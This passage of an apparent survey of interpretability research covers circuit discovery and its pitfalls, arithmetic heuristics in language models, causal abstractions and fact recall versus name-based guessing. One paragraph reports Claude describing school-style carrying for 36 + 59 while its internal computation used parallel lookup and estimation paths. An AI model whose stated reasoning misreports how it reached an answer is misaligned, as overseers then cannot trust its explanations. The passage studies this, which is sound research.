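1. Estimate how much each connection contributed to the answer, separately for each example.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total contribution, and record only which connections are in the set.
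3. Compress each record, which can cover about a million connections, to 20 numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, to group examples with similar numbers.
5. Run an ordinary circuit-discovery method on each group.

The method clusters examples without labels for their task or variant. When the researchers gave it mixtures of different tasks, every cluster in all three models contained examples of only one task. It also separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed both ways. All the indirect object examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples were in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for a random split. The circuits from those clusters were less clear-cut, with different circuits clearly covering different variants in four of the seven pairs. Random splits of the data produced a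 boundary in two.

For the other 129 pairs, circuits from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random splits. Clusters can also reflect differences between inputs that do not matter to the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, 189 of the 196 examples in one cluster had the simplest of three repeating patterns, although each pattern's circuit transferred to the other two. Rai and colleagues therefore treat a cluster as a hypothesis about a mechanism, to be checked with transfer tests.

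The researchers also had to specify how many groups the algorithm should make within a task. When the algorithm set the number automatically, it typically split two or three variants into ten groups. Assigning a new example to a group while the model is in use remains an open problem. An overseer would need a solution to find out which mechanism produced a particular answer.

### Circuits that look specialised

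*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, varies how common the words in a copying task are, which should not affect how a model does the task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model has to copy the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands, according to how often each word occurs in the models' training text, and added a control condition that followed natural frequencies. They used three sets of prompts for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

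The discovery method, ACDC, starts with all of a model's connections and removes each one that barely affects the output. It seemed to find specialised circuits. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. Circuits for rare words were larger in the four bigger models. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits for more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones.

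But the differences between bands were much smaller than those between repeated runs. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared an average of 36.6%. Between 87% and 93% of the connections that seemed specific to one band appeared in only one of the three runs.

The team then tested whether those connections helped specifically with their own band. They started from the connections common to all five conditions, added the ones found only in a particular band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other bands divided by the gain on the band the connections came from. A value near 1 means the connections help on all bands, and a value near 0 means they help only on their own. In the largest model, the average gain was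 0.733 on the other bands and 0.756 on the original band, giving a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The lowest value was 0.81, in the smallest model. Connections labelled as specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

A shared core of connections, those that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. But connections common to all five recovered only 14% in the largest model. Larger models appear to have several connections that can do the same job, and ACDC keeps different ones on different runs, so few end up in every circuit.

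The team calls this mismatch phantom specialization, in which the circuits differ in structure but there is no reliable evidence that they compute anything different. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) includes a theorem that also supports this possibility, showing that under certain assumptions one task can have circuits that do not overlap at all.

The one real effect of word frequency was on timing. The models settled on a rare word 78% to 90% of the way through their layers, compared with 61% to 72% for a common word. The same mechanism can evidently take more layers to reach an answer on some inputs, so a difference in timing is also weak evidence of a different mechanism.

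### Which connections stay on during the test

These findings depend on how researchers isolate a circuit. In edge-level evaluation, they keep only the connections that the method selected. In source-level evaluation, they keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. A head with one selected connection and 200 others would then keep all 201.

In the biggest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 0.12 when evaluated at the edge level and about 0.97 at the source level. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect, because it restores connections the circuit lacks. It would also hide most of the differences between circuits, since two circuits that select different connections from the same heads would be nearly identical during the test.

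### Could the tests have found a real difference?

Success on a transfer test means little if the test never fails, so the Darmstadt team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of each prompt indicated which rule to use. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word after it. After the other, it had to ignore the rest of the context and answer from a memorised table.

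Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the team confirmed that the rules used different parts in six of these models. Disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but left the memorised answers intact, and disabling the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. The team then ran the same discovery and transfer tests as before. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

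*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* thus shows that its tests can detect two clearly separate mechanisms. It is less certain that they would detect a subtler difference. The two rules had almost nothing in common, whereas the three mechanisms for entity binding work together on the same answer. The circuits also record which components are connected, but not at which words they connect or what signal passes between them. In GPT-2 small, for example, the same name mover head responds to different signals depending on the order of the names, which a list of connections would not show.

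The team's interchange test has a similar limit. It replaced the internal state at the last word of one prompt with the state from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did no better. But the swaps worked best late in the network, for example at layer 23 of 24, where the state may mostly encode the word the model is about to produce. Such a swap could succeed even if two different mechanisms had chosen the word. A test of the mechanism has to swap an intermediate result, such as the position in the entity-binding example.

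The main finding also held on a second task, where the model chose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. Circuits for different bands again transferred well, with a transfer efficiency of 0.94 to 0.99. The team ran only the structural and transfer tests on this task.

### When the better circuit gets the lower score

A transfer test compares the faithfulness scores of two circuits on the same prompts, so it relies on the better circuit scoring higher. Geng and colleagues reported in October 2026 that among discovered circuits, the worse one sometimes scores higher. They also found this reversal in pairs they built without a discovery method, by swapping parts in and out of known circuits while keeping the size fixed.

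When activations from other prompts replaced those outside the circuit, the worse of two altered circuits got the better score in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the language-model task. When zeros were used instead, this happened in 53.4% of pairs on the task of completing a range of years. In those pairs, the worse circuit reproduced the right behaviour 25.5 percentage points less often on average than the other.

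To test whether the replaced inputs had caused the errors, the researchers selected 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. They restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits and left the circuits unchanged. In 96 pairs, at least one partial restoration corrected the ranking on both sets. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the possible groups of signals was enough, typically the signals into a single component. So the wrong rankings depended partly on what the test fed into the circuits. The researchers note that they measured behaviour, and that a circuit can match a model's answers without containing its mechanism.

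This casts more doubt on small differences between circuits than on large ones. When the replacement values came from other prompts, the discovered circuits that were wrongly preferred were on average only one or two percentage points worse at reproducing the model's answers. The gap between 0.27 and 0.93 in entity binding is unlikely to be an error of this kind, but a shortfall of six points could be. The Darmstadt team's results also depended on the replacement values. Band-specific connections had an accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 on their own band when the replacements came from other prompts. With zeros or averages, the advantage was no longer significant, although zeros left the larger models with so little accuracy that an advantage would have been hard to detect.

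### What one-way transfer leaves open

Most pairs that Rai and colleagues tested transferred in only one direction. They suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or that the mechanisms may be distinct but overlap. The Darmstadt results suggest a third explanation, that the mechanism is the same and one circuit is more complete. In the copying task, circuits for rare words were larger and transferred better. In the task of choosing "is" or "are", circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

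Rai and colleagues kept all their circuits to 5% of connections, so differences in size cannot explain the asymmetries, but differences in quality could. The last-item circuit did better on first-item questions than the first-item circuit did, which suggests that the first-item circuit was missing something useful. In Llama, the circuit for indirect object prompts with three names also beat the two-name circuit on two-name prompts, by 0.98 to 0.90. Harder prompts may force the discovery method to include connections that it can leave out for easy prompts, even though they help on those too.

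The test of band-specific connections could help decide between these explanations. Researchers would add the connections found only on last-item prompts to the first-item circuit, then measure how its performance changed on both kinds of question. If it improved equally on both, the first-item circuit was probably incomplete. If it improved only on last-item questions, the added connections probably belong to a mechanism that the model does not need for the first item.

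### The evidence needed to call two mechanisms distinct

The table orders the evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence of a difference | What else could explain it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The circuits share few connections | Repeated discovery runs also differ | Compare with the overlap between runs on the same kind of prompt |
| Transfer fails in one direction | One circuit is larger or more complete | Match the sizes, and test where the extra connections help |
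| Transfer fails in both directions | A poor discovery run, or replacement values that suit one circuit better | Repeat the discovery, and try other replacement values |
| Swapping an intermediate result fails | The model encodes the same result differently on the two kinds of prompt | Look for a consistent translation between the encodings |
| Disabling some parts damages only one kind of answer | Backup parts rescue the other kind | Find other parts whose removal has the opposite effect |

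Researchers can gather the last two kinds of evidence from the full model, without having to cut out a circuit and feed it artificial inputs. In the two-rule transformers, the disabling test gave clear results in both directions before anyone had looked for a circuit.

By these standards, the first row is weak evidence in the variant experiments. The average overlap between two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts was 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of variants that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even 0.45 is far above the 0.026 expected from random selections. The case for separate mechanisms within a task rests mainly on the four pairs with substantial failures in both directions, and repeated discovery runs could still weaken it.

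The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. One varied word frequency, which leaves the copying procedure the same, while the other varied the list length and the position asked about, which may require a different procedure. Their results agree where their tasks are most alike, since all nine sequence-completion pairs transferred in both directions, as the copying circuits largely did. The studies differ mainly on how much low overlap adds to the case for separate mechanisms. The repeated runs in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are strong evidence that it adds little.

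A circuit can transfer successfully even when the model uses more than one mechanism, because a circuit that contains two will work wherever either is in use. The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding worked on both tasks. Transfer between frequency bands shows that the bands do not differ, but each band could still contain the same mixture of mechanisms. The addition circuits transferred well between wordings of a problem, but they would also do so if the model added numbers with many heuristics and used different ones for different sums.

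## Addition: heuristics, partial sums and algorithms that depend on the input

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that four language models add numbers by combining many narrow rules, with a different selection of rules applying to each sum. On this account, the models neither recall sums memorised from their training text nor use the general procedure taught in school, which is to add the digits column by column from the right and carry when a column reaches ten.

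### Locating the neurons behind an answer

The researchers worked mainly with Llama3-8B and used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. Llama3 treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step. They patched in activations from prompts with different answers and scored each component by

E = ½ [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

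Here r is the right answer, r′ is the answer to the other prompt, and P and P* are the probabilities before and after the patch. A component scores highly if patching it makes r′ more likely or r less likely.

Only a few attention heads mattered. Three of them were used in all four arithmetic operations, and each copied one item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the "=" sign. The MLPs in the second half of the network did most of the remaining computation. A probe could read the answer reliably only at the "=" sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The circuit's average faithfulness was 0.96.

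An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

m = Σ h(n) v(n)

The activation h(n) depends on the input, while v(n) is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. The researchers plotted the activations of these neurons against the two numbers in the prompt and found several kinds of rule, which they call heuristics:

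- A range heuristic is active when one of the numbers, or the result, falls in an interval. One neuron in layer 24 responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180.
- A remainder heuristic is active when a number or result leaves a certain remainder, for example when it is even.
- A digit-pattern heuristic is active for certain digits in certain places, such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units.
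- An identical-operands heuristic is active when the two numbers are equal.
- A multi-result heuristic, found only in division, promotes a small set of unrelated answers.

Some of these neurons directly raise the logits of the answers that fit their rule. Others respond to a single number and pass information to later layers. A neuron received a label if the prompts that activated it most overlapped by at least 60% with the prompts that satisfied the rule. By that standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic. This is a fairly loose standard, because a neuron can miss up to 40% of the cases its label covers.

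### Which heuristics apply to which sum

The table applies these definitions to three sums.

| Heuristic | 36 + 59 = 95 | 37 + 59 = 96 | 48 + 48 = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number is even | Yes | No | Yes |
| First number is between 30 and 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second number ends in 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The two numbers are equal | No | No | Yes |
| Result is between 80 and 110 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
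| Result ends in 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Result leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Yes | No | No |

A few rules together can determine an answer, though no single rule does. For 36 + 59, the range leaves 31 candidates, the final 5 reduces them to 85, 95 and 105, and the remainder leaves only 95. In the model, each active neuron slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit its rule, and the model outputs the answer with the largest total increase. Changing 36 to 37 changes several of the active rules. The last two sums have the same answer but activate different rules. A real model may lack a neuron for some of these rules, or have one that fails to activate on a particular sum.

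Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by disabling neurons in two ways. First, they disabled all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on prompts that satisfied the heuristic's rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on prompts that did not. The loss was partial because other heuristics still supported the right answer and some of the neurons had not responded to those prompts anyway. Second, they took one correctly answered prompt at a time, worked out from its numbers and answer which heuristics should apply, and disabled neurons from those. This reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer from the heuristics predicted to apply brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

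The second experiment is the better evidence about single answers because the researchers predicted which neurons would matter for each prompt. They also compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. They had expected the wrong answers to have fewer applicable neurons, but the wrong answers had more on average, although those neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly lower. In this small sample, Llama's errors seem to come from the same heuristics supporting the correct answer less strongly, with no sign of a separate mechanism for mistakes.

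Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, such as those of Rai and colleagues, cannot show this variation, because an MLP node includes all its neurons, whichever ones a sum uses. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared heads and MLPs with individual neurons across five models and six tasks, including addition. They took the most important 10% of components for each prompt and measured what share were also important in at least half of the task's other prompts. The median was 88.6% for heads and MLPs and 3.9% for neurons. Some of that gap is probably noise in the estimates, since two ways of ranking neurons produced circuits for the same task that shared 16% of their combined neurons.

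### The same sum in digits, words and code

A model may solve an arithmetic problem in one format and fail on it in another. Llama-3-8B correctly answered 96.9% of 2,520 multiplications when they were written as Python code, 75.4% as plain symbols and 65.3% as word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether models use different circuits for different formats. They ranked the neurons in three Llama models separately for each format, then kept those that ranked highly in all three formats.

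In every format, disabling the shared neurons quickly reduced performance, while disabling random neurons had little effect. Naganna and colleagues then found problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format.

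The repair is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the percentages. The copied neurons are in the second half of the network, at the last token, and many of them directly promote particular answers. Copying them may only transfer an answer that the successful run had already worked out, which would succeed regardless of how the failed run had been computing. The experiment also didn't compare the attention heads and earlier layers, which have to extract two numbers and an operation from a story about apples.

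The shared neurons' labels only partly matched across formats. In Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same kinds of heuristic in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between the labels in two formats, and a small change can add or remove a label for a neuron near the 60% threshold. The model clearly uses many of the same neurons across formats, but a neuron labelled from plain sums may respond somewhat differently in code.

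### Circuits that change with the number of digits

In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested Gemma-2 2B on adding much longer numbers. Each number had one to eight digits, which makes 64 combinations of lengths. The model did worse on longer numbers, and better when the longer number came first. From this pattern, they proposed three groups of sums: those with numbers of equal length, those with a single-digit number, and all the others.

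They then used activation patching to measure how important each attention head was for each combination. The results roughly followed the proposed groups. When the numbers were equally long, most of the influential heads were in layers 14 to 17. Sums with a single-digit number also relied heavily on early layers, and in the third group the influence was spread through the network. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves sums of two single digits from memory and reuses the same circuit for longer sums.

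They call their evidence preliminary, and it supports a change of circuit much better than a change of algorithm. They patched only attention heads because they assumed that MLPs mainly recall facts, but Nikankin and colleagues found that MLPs affect arithmetic answers more than heads do. They compared the heads' scores by correlation and on a two-dimensional map, and did not work out the algorithm for any of the groups. A single algorithm could also depend on different heads when it has more digits to keep track of.

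Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, repeated the study with all of the model's roughly 79,000 connections, including those of the MLPs. The importance of connection e was

c(e) = average of [ L(model without e) − L(full model) ]

where L measures performance on the task. Sun ranked the connections by importance for each of the 64 combinations and treated two combinations as equivalent if their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. This produced about five families. At a threshold of 0.4 there was only one family, and as the threshold approached 1 the number rose to 64. The number of "different circuits" is therefore largely a choice of threshold.

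The families correspond to differences in performance. Sums with the longer number first fell into a different family from sums with it second, and in some cases swapping the numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A model that fully used the rule a + b = b + a would not show such a gap. But Sun acknowledges that different circuits may carry out the same procedure, and the connection rankings cannot show whether two families use the same procedure or different ones.

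A model that uses different circuits for different inputs can still be reliable. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small model trained to add. The model learned a specific circuit for each kind of difficult case, with some intermediate results shared between circuits, and reached 99.9999% accuracy. Its developers could check that the circuits covered every difficult case they had identified, which is much harder to do for a general language model.

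### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced a single sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku. The attribution graph contained two main kinds of path, which ran in parallel:

- One path found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 fed into a "lookup table" feature for that pair, which led to features for a sum ending in 5.
- Another path estimated the size. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.

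Together they give 95. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum to pick out the right one. Here the estimate is 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. The model does not need a separate step to carry the 1, because the estimate already includes it.

Anthropic's researchers checked the paths by suppressing features in the model itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which kept the tens digit but changed the last digit to the one 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The two paths are therefore largely separable, though the details do not always fit this pattern.

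When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". The graph for the original answer in that conversation contained the same features as before and showed no sign of this procedure. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Similar mismatches between stated and actual reasoning occur in longer problems.

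One graph of one sum does not show that language models never represent a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied sums of several numbers and found that the internal states for each output digit separate further according to the carry coming into that column. Carrying is also where models often go wrong in long additions. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) attributes 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's to two causes. Either the model shifted one of the numbers out of line, or it misjudged a borderline carry, where a column adds up to 9 or 10. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, its chance of avoiding all such errors in a sum with n of them is

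(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 10, this is about 60%. The observed errors largely fit this pattern. A slightly imprecise estimate of size would produce errors at exactly these points, but the errors alone are not enough to confirm that this is the cause.

The model also uses parts of this mechanism on inputs that don't look like sums. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. A list of prompts that contain a plus sign would therefore miss some of the model's additions.

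For 36 + 59, the model both looked up the answer and estimated it. Describing how much each path contributed would still leave out that they supply different information. The last-digit path cannot choose between 85 and 95, and the size path cannot choose between 94 and 95.

### Dividing the inputs between causal models

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) propose a way to describe a network that works differently on different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They also wrote several causal models, which are small algorithms with named intermediate steps, of what the network might be doing. One model computes P = X + Y and then outputs P + Z. Others add a different pair first, or keep one number separate until the end.

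They tested each causal model with interchange interventions at every layer. Up to layer 4, the network still held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had added all of them. Between these layers, every causal model with a meaningful intermediate step was only partly accurate, although models that add X and Y first fitted better than those that add another pair first. This may be because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its computation at Y cannot use Z.

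Pîslar and colleagues therefore divided the inputs into groups and assigned each group its own causal model. They assigned any remaining inputs to a trivial model, whose only intermediate step is the complete sum. The trivial model is always accurate, but it explains nothing about how the network computes the sum.

This creates a trade-off between two quantities. Strength is the share of inputs that receive a real explanation:

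strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

Faithfulness here means interchange intervention accuracy, not the score of an isolated circuit. An explanation that assigns every input to the trivial model has perfect faithfulness but zero strength. Replacing the trivial model with a single substantive causal model gives full strength, but the explanation will then be wrong for some inputs.

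To find the division, the researchers first tested every pair among the 1,000 possible inputs. For each causal model, a pair received a weight w of 1 if swapping the intermediate value worked in both directions, 0.5 if it worked in one, and 0 if it worked in neither. The faithfulness of a causal model on a set of N inputs is then the average weight over all pairs:

faithfulness = 2 Σ w / (N(N − 1))

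The algorithm ranks the inputs by how well they pair with others and adds them to a group as long as faithfulness on the group stays above a chosen threshold. It keeps the largest group that any causal model can cover, removes those inputs and repeats with the rest. In a small example with eight inputs, a causal model scores 8/28, or about 0.29, on all of them and 0.45 on a group of five. With a threshold of 0.4, it would explain those five and leave the other three.

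In the arithmetic task, the researchers applied this to layer 7. When they required a faithfulness of at least 0.9, combined models explained more inputs than any of their parts alone, and the combination of all the causal models explained the most. At 0.8, the advantage disappeared. An overseer who accepted a faithfulness of 0.8 would therefore have little reason to suspect that one causal model was the wrong description for some inputs. In a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single causal models explained at most half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%.

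The groups need not correspond to different algorithms. At layer 7, the network might have already added X and Y for one input but not yet for another, and then complete both sums in the same way. Pîslar and colleagues describe the causal models as different points in a computation. Their method also assigns each input exactly one causal model, so it would not capture an answer like Claude's 95, which depended on two paths at once.

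The division does not directly apply to a new input either. The algorithm assigns only the 1,000 sums to groups, and 11 + 3 + 5 is not one of them. A researcher could place it by testing swaps between the new sum and the members of each group, but this would take many runs of the model for every answer. A simple rule, such as "X is at most 3", would need far less computation, but the algorithm does not produce one. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) starts from the same pairwise tests and sets out a four-step procedure for extending the division beyond the inputs analysed. A simple rule would still put some new inputs in the wrong group, so it could support a random-draw claim but not a single-answer claim.

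## Fact completion: recall, name-based guesses and two-step lookups

A language model cannot work out where someone was born the way it can work out a sum it has never seen. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" only because the name sounds Swedish, without recalling the fact. That answer is correct, but a model that relies on the name would also answer "Sweden" for a woman with a similar name who was born in Minnesota.

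### Collecting clean examples

Saynova and colleagues developed a method called PRISM, which builds a set of examples for each of four scenarios. These come from GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small:

- In exact fact recall, the model has memorised the fact. It completes "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" with "Singapore", which is correct.
- In heuristics recall, the model answers confidently from a surface cue. It makes "Hirashima Hideyoshi", an invented person, a citizen of Japan.
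- In guesswork, the model gives the right kind of answer without confidence. It says that Sonar Kollektiv originated in Russia, when the right answer is Berlin.
- In generic language modelling, the model continues a text at a point that does not call for a fact.

Three tests assign examples to these scenarios. The first checks whether the model completed a fact, so a question about a birthplace needs a place as its answer. The second checks confidence by rewording the prompt, for example from "was born in" to "is originally from". An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and as a guess if it appears for only one.

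The third test uses three filters to detect surface cues. One queries the model about where the person's name is common and flags the original answer if it is among the ten most likely replies. Another replaces the name with "He" or "She" to see whether the wording alone suggests the answer. The last checks whether the name contains the answer, as when GPT-2 XL outputs "Hell" as the place "Olre Hellspirit" was originally from.

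A filter can detect that a cue was available, but not whether the model used it, so the researchers also control what the model could have memorised. Their heuristic examples use only invented people, places and organisations. For recall, they keep only correct answers with no detected cue, about real subjects whose Wikipedia pages had enough visitors to make memorisation likely.

PRISM selects clean examples rather than trying to classify every answer. It would probably leave out Astrid Lindgren, because the heuristic set excludes real people and the recall set excludes people whose names hint at the answer. The selection is also narrow, since GPT-2 XL's 1,322 recall examples are rewordings of only 191 facts.

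### What was in the 1,209 examples

In an influential 2022 paper, Meng and colleagues concluded that when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, MLPs in its middle layers retrieve it at the last token of the subject's name. Their evidence came from 1,209 prompts that the model completed correctly, and they assumed that a correct completion meant recall.

Saynova and colleagues ran their filters on these prompts and found that the model was likely to rely on heuristics for 510 of them. The wording suggested the answer in 335 of these, the name did in 155, and both did in 20. About 365 prompts concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. Of these, 172 were also in the first group, so 703 prompts, or 58% of the total, failed at least one of the two checks. The researchers counted 478 prompts as likely exact recall. Some of those may still be guesses, because the confidence test needs several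 wordings of each fact and each fact had only one here.

Not all of the 510 prompts are established cases of guessing from a cue. Outside the overlap of 172, most concern subjects well known enough for the model to have memorised the fact. For those 338 or so prompts, as for the one about Lindgren, a correct answer could come from memory or from a guess based on the cue, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

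### How the scenarios differ inside the model

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In this method, researchers corrupt the model's representation of the subject, which makes the original answer less likely. They then restore one internal state at a time and measure how much of that answer's lost probability returns.

Saynova and colleagues repeated this for each scenario. They also used attention knockout, which blocks attention from the last position in the prompt to the subject, and measured how far the answer's probability fell. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL.

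| Scenario | Where restoring a state helped most | Fall in probability when the subject was blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Middle-layer MLPs at the end of the subject | 80% |
| Heuristics recall | No particular position | Little or none |
| Guesswork | Late layers at the last position | 40% |
| Generic language modelling | Late layers at the last position | 7% |

Only exact recall clearly showed the pattern that Meng and colleagues had described. But when Saynova and colleagues pooled 330 recall examples with 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses, the average also showed the pattern, even though two thirds of the examples did not support the conclusion that the average suggested. The recall examples may have more influence on the average because the model is more confident when it recalls a fact. Saynova and colleagues claim only that a mixture could have produced the 2022 results.

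The heuristic results have a similar problem. Blocking the name should affect guesses based on the name, but it need not affect guesses based on the wording. The heuristic set contains both kinds, so the average may describe neither well. The heuristic set also uses invented subjects, while the recall set uses famous ones. Some of the internal difference between the two sets could therefore come from how familiar the name is, regardless of how the model then uses it.

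The filters also miss some cues. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects for which no filter found a cue. For example, it associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. This association is neither recall of a fact about Nina nor a guess about where a name comes from.

### Questions that need two facts

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model can also go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", because the two names often occur together in its training text.

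*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes "shortcut neurons" that link the first entity directly to the last. Researchers found them while studying knowledge editing, in which they change one stored fact and check whether related answers change with it. A model that stores the two-step answer separately will keep giving the old answer after the edit.

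The SOCRATES dataset, from 2024, leaves out two-step questions that a model could answer without working out the middle step. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born is meant to identify the year, 1984, and then the host. But it could answer "the United States" simply because many documents mention Johansson and the United States together. Most companies do not publish their training data, so the dataset was checked against a substitute collection of 4.8 billion documents. It excludes questions whose first entity and answer appeared together in that collection, and questions whose answer a model might guess from part of the question.

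The final dataset has 7,232 cases. Among questions where a model knew both facts separately, the best models of 2024 combined them about 80% of the time when the middle fact was a country, but only 5% to 6% of the time when it was a year. A single score for "two-step reasoning" would have hidden this difference. The filter is also imperfect, since a model may have seen the two names together in a document that the substitute collection lacks.

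Teaching a model invented facts avoids this uncertainty. No earlier document could link the first entity to the answer, so a correct answer must come from combining the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments of this kind on several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. They could therefore take two steps internally, though not with every pair of facts they had learned.

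A model might also guess the middle fact instead of skipping it. Asked for the currency of the country where Astrid Lindgren was born, it could guess Sweden from her name and then recall that Sweden uses the krona. This would still be a real two-step computation, but the first step would be unreliable. Finding "Sweden" among the model's internal states would confirm the two steps, but not that the model knew anything about Lindgren.

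### Newer models

By October 2026, open models could combine many pairs of facts from memory, but far from all. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, with written reasoning switched off. A two-fact question might be "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" The test included a chain only if the model answered correctly when asked about each fact separately. The table gives the range across models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families.

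| Source of the facts | Two facts | Six facts |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 37–64% | 2–6% |
| Prompt only, with invented names | 100% | 4–29% |
| Prompt and memory, with real names | Not stated | 36–71% |

In the second condition, the prompt also contained 16 decoy chains with the same kinds of relation, so the models had to follow the right chain from its start. Their perfect scores on two facts suggest that the difficulty with memory comes from retrieving one fact and using it to retrieve the next.

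The results from memory may still include shortcuts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two non-neighbouring entities. This filter is weaker than the one for SOCRATES, because a film and its director's birth year can appear in the same article without a direct link in Wikidata. The figures of 37% to 64% are therefore not directly comparable with the 2024 results.

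Closed models have become much better at multi-step lookups. On a set of questions that chained unrelated facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the number of Colorado's representatives in Congress, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-step questions and 18% of three-step questions correctly. Adding a string of filler numbers after the question, which gave it more computation before it had to answer, raised these scores to 60% and 34%.

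OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can answer questions that take more than two steps. In a small test with 24 hand-written questions, one started from Belgrade's airport, which is named after the inventor Nikola Tesla. The model had to count the letters in "Tesla" and name the element with that atomic number, which is boron. Astra was right in all 20 attempts, compared with 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the question identified Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol never was. Astra probably didn't learn this answer from text that mentions the Danube and boron together.

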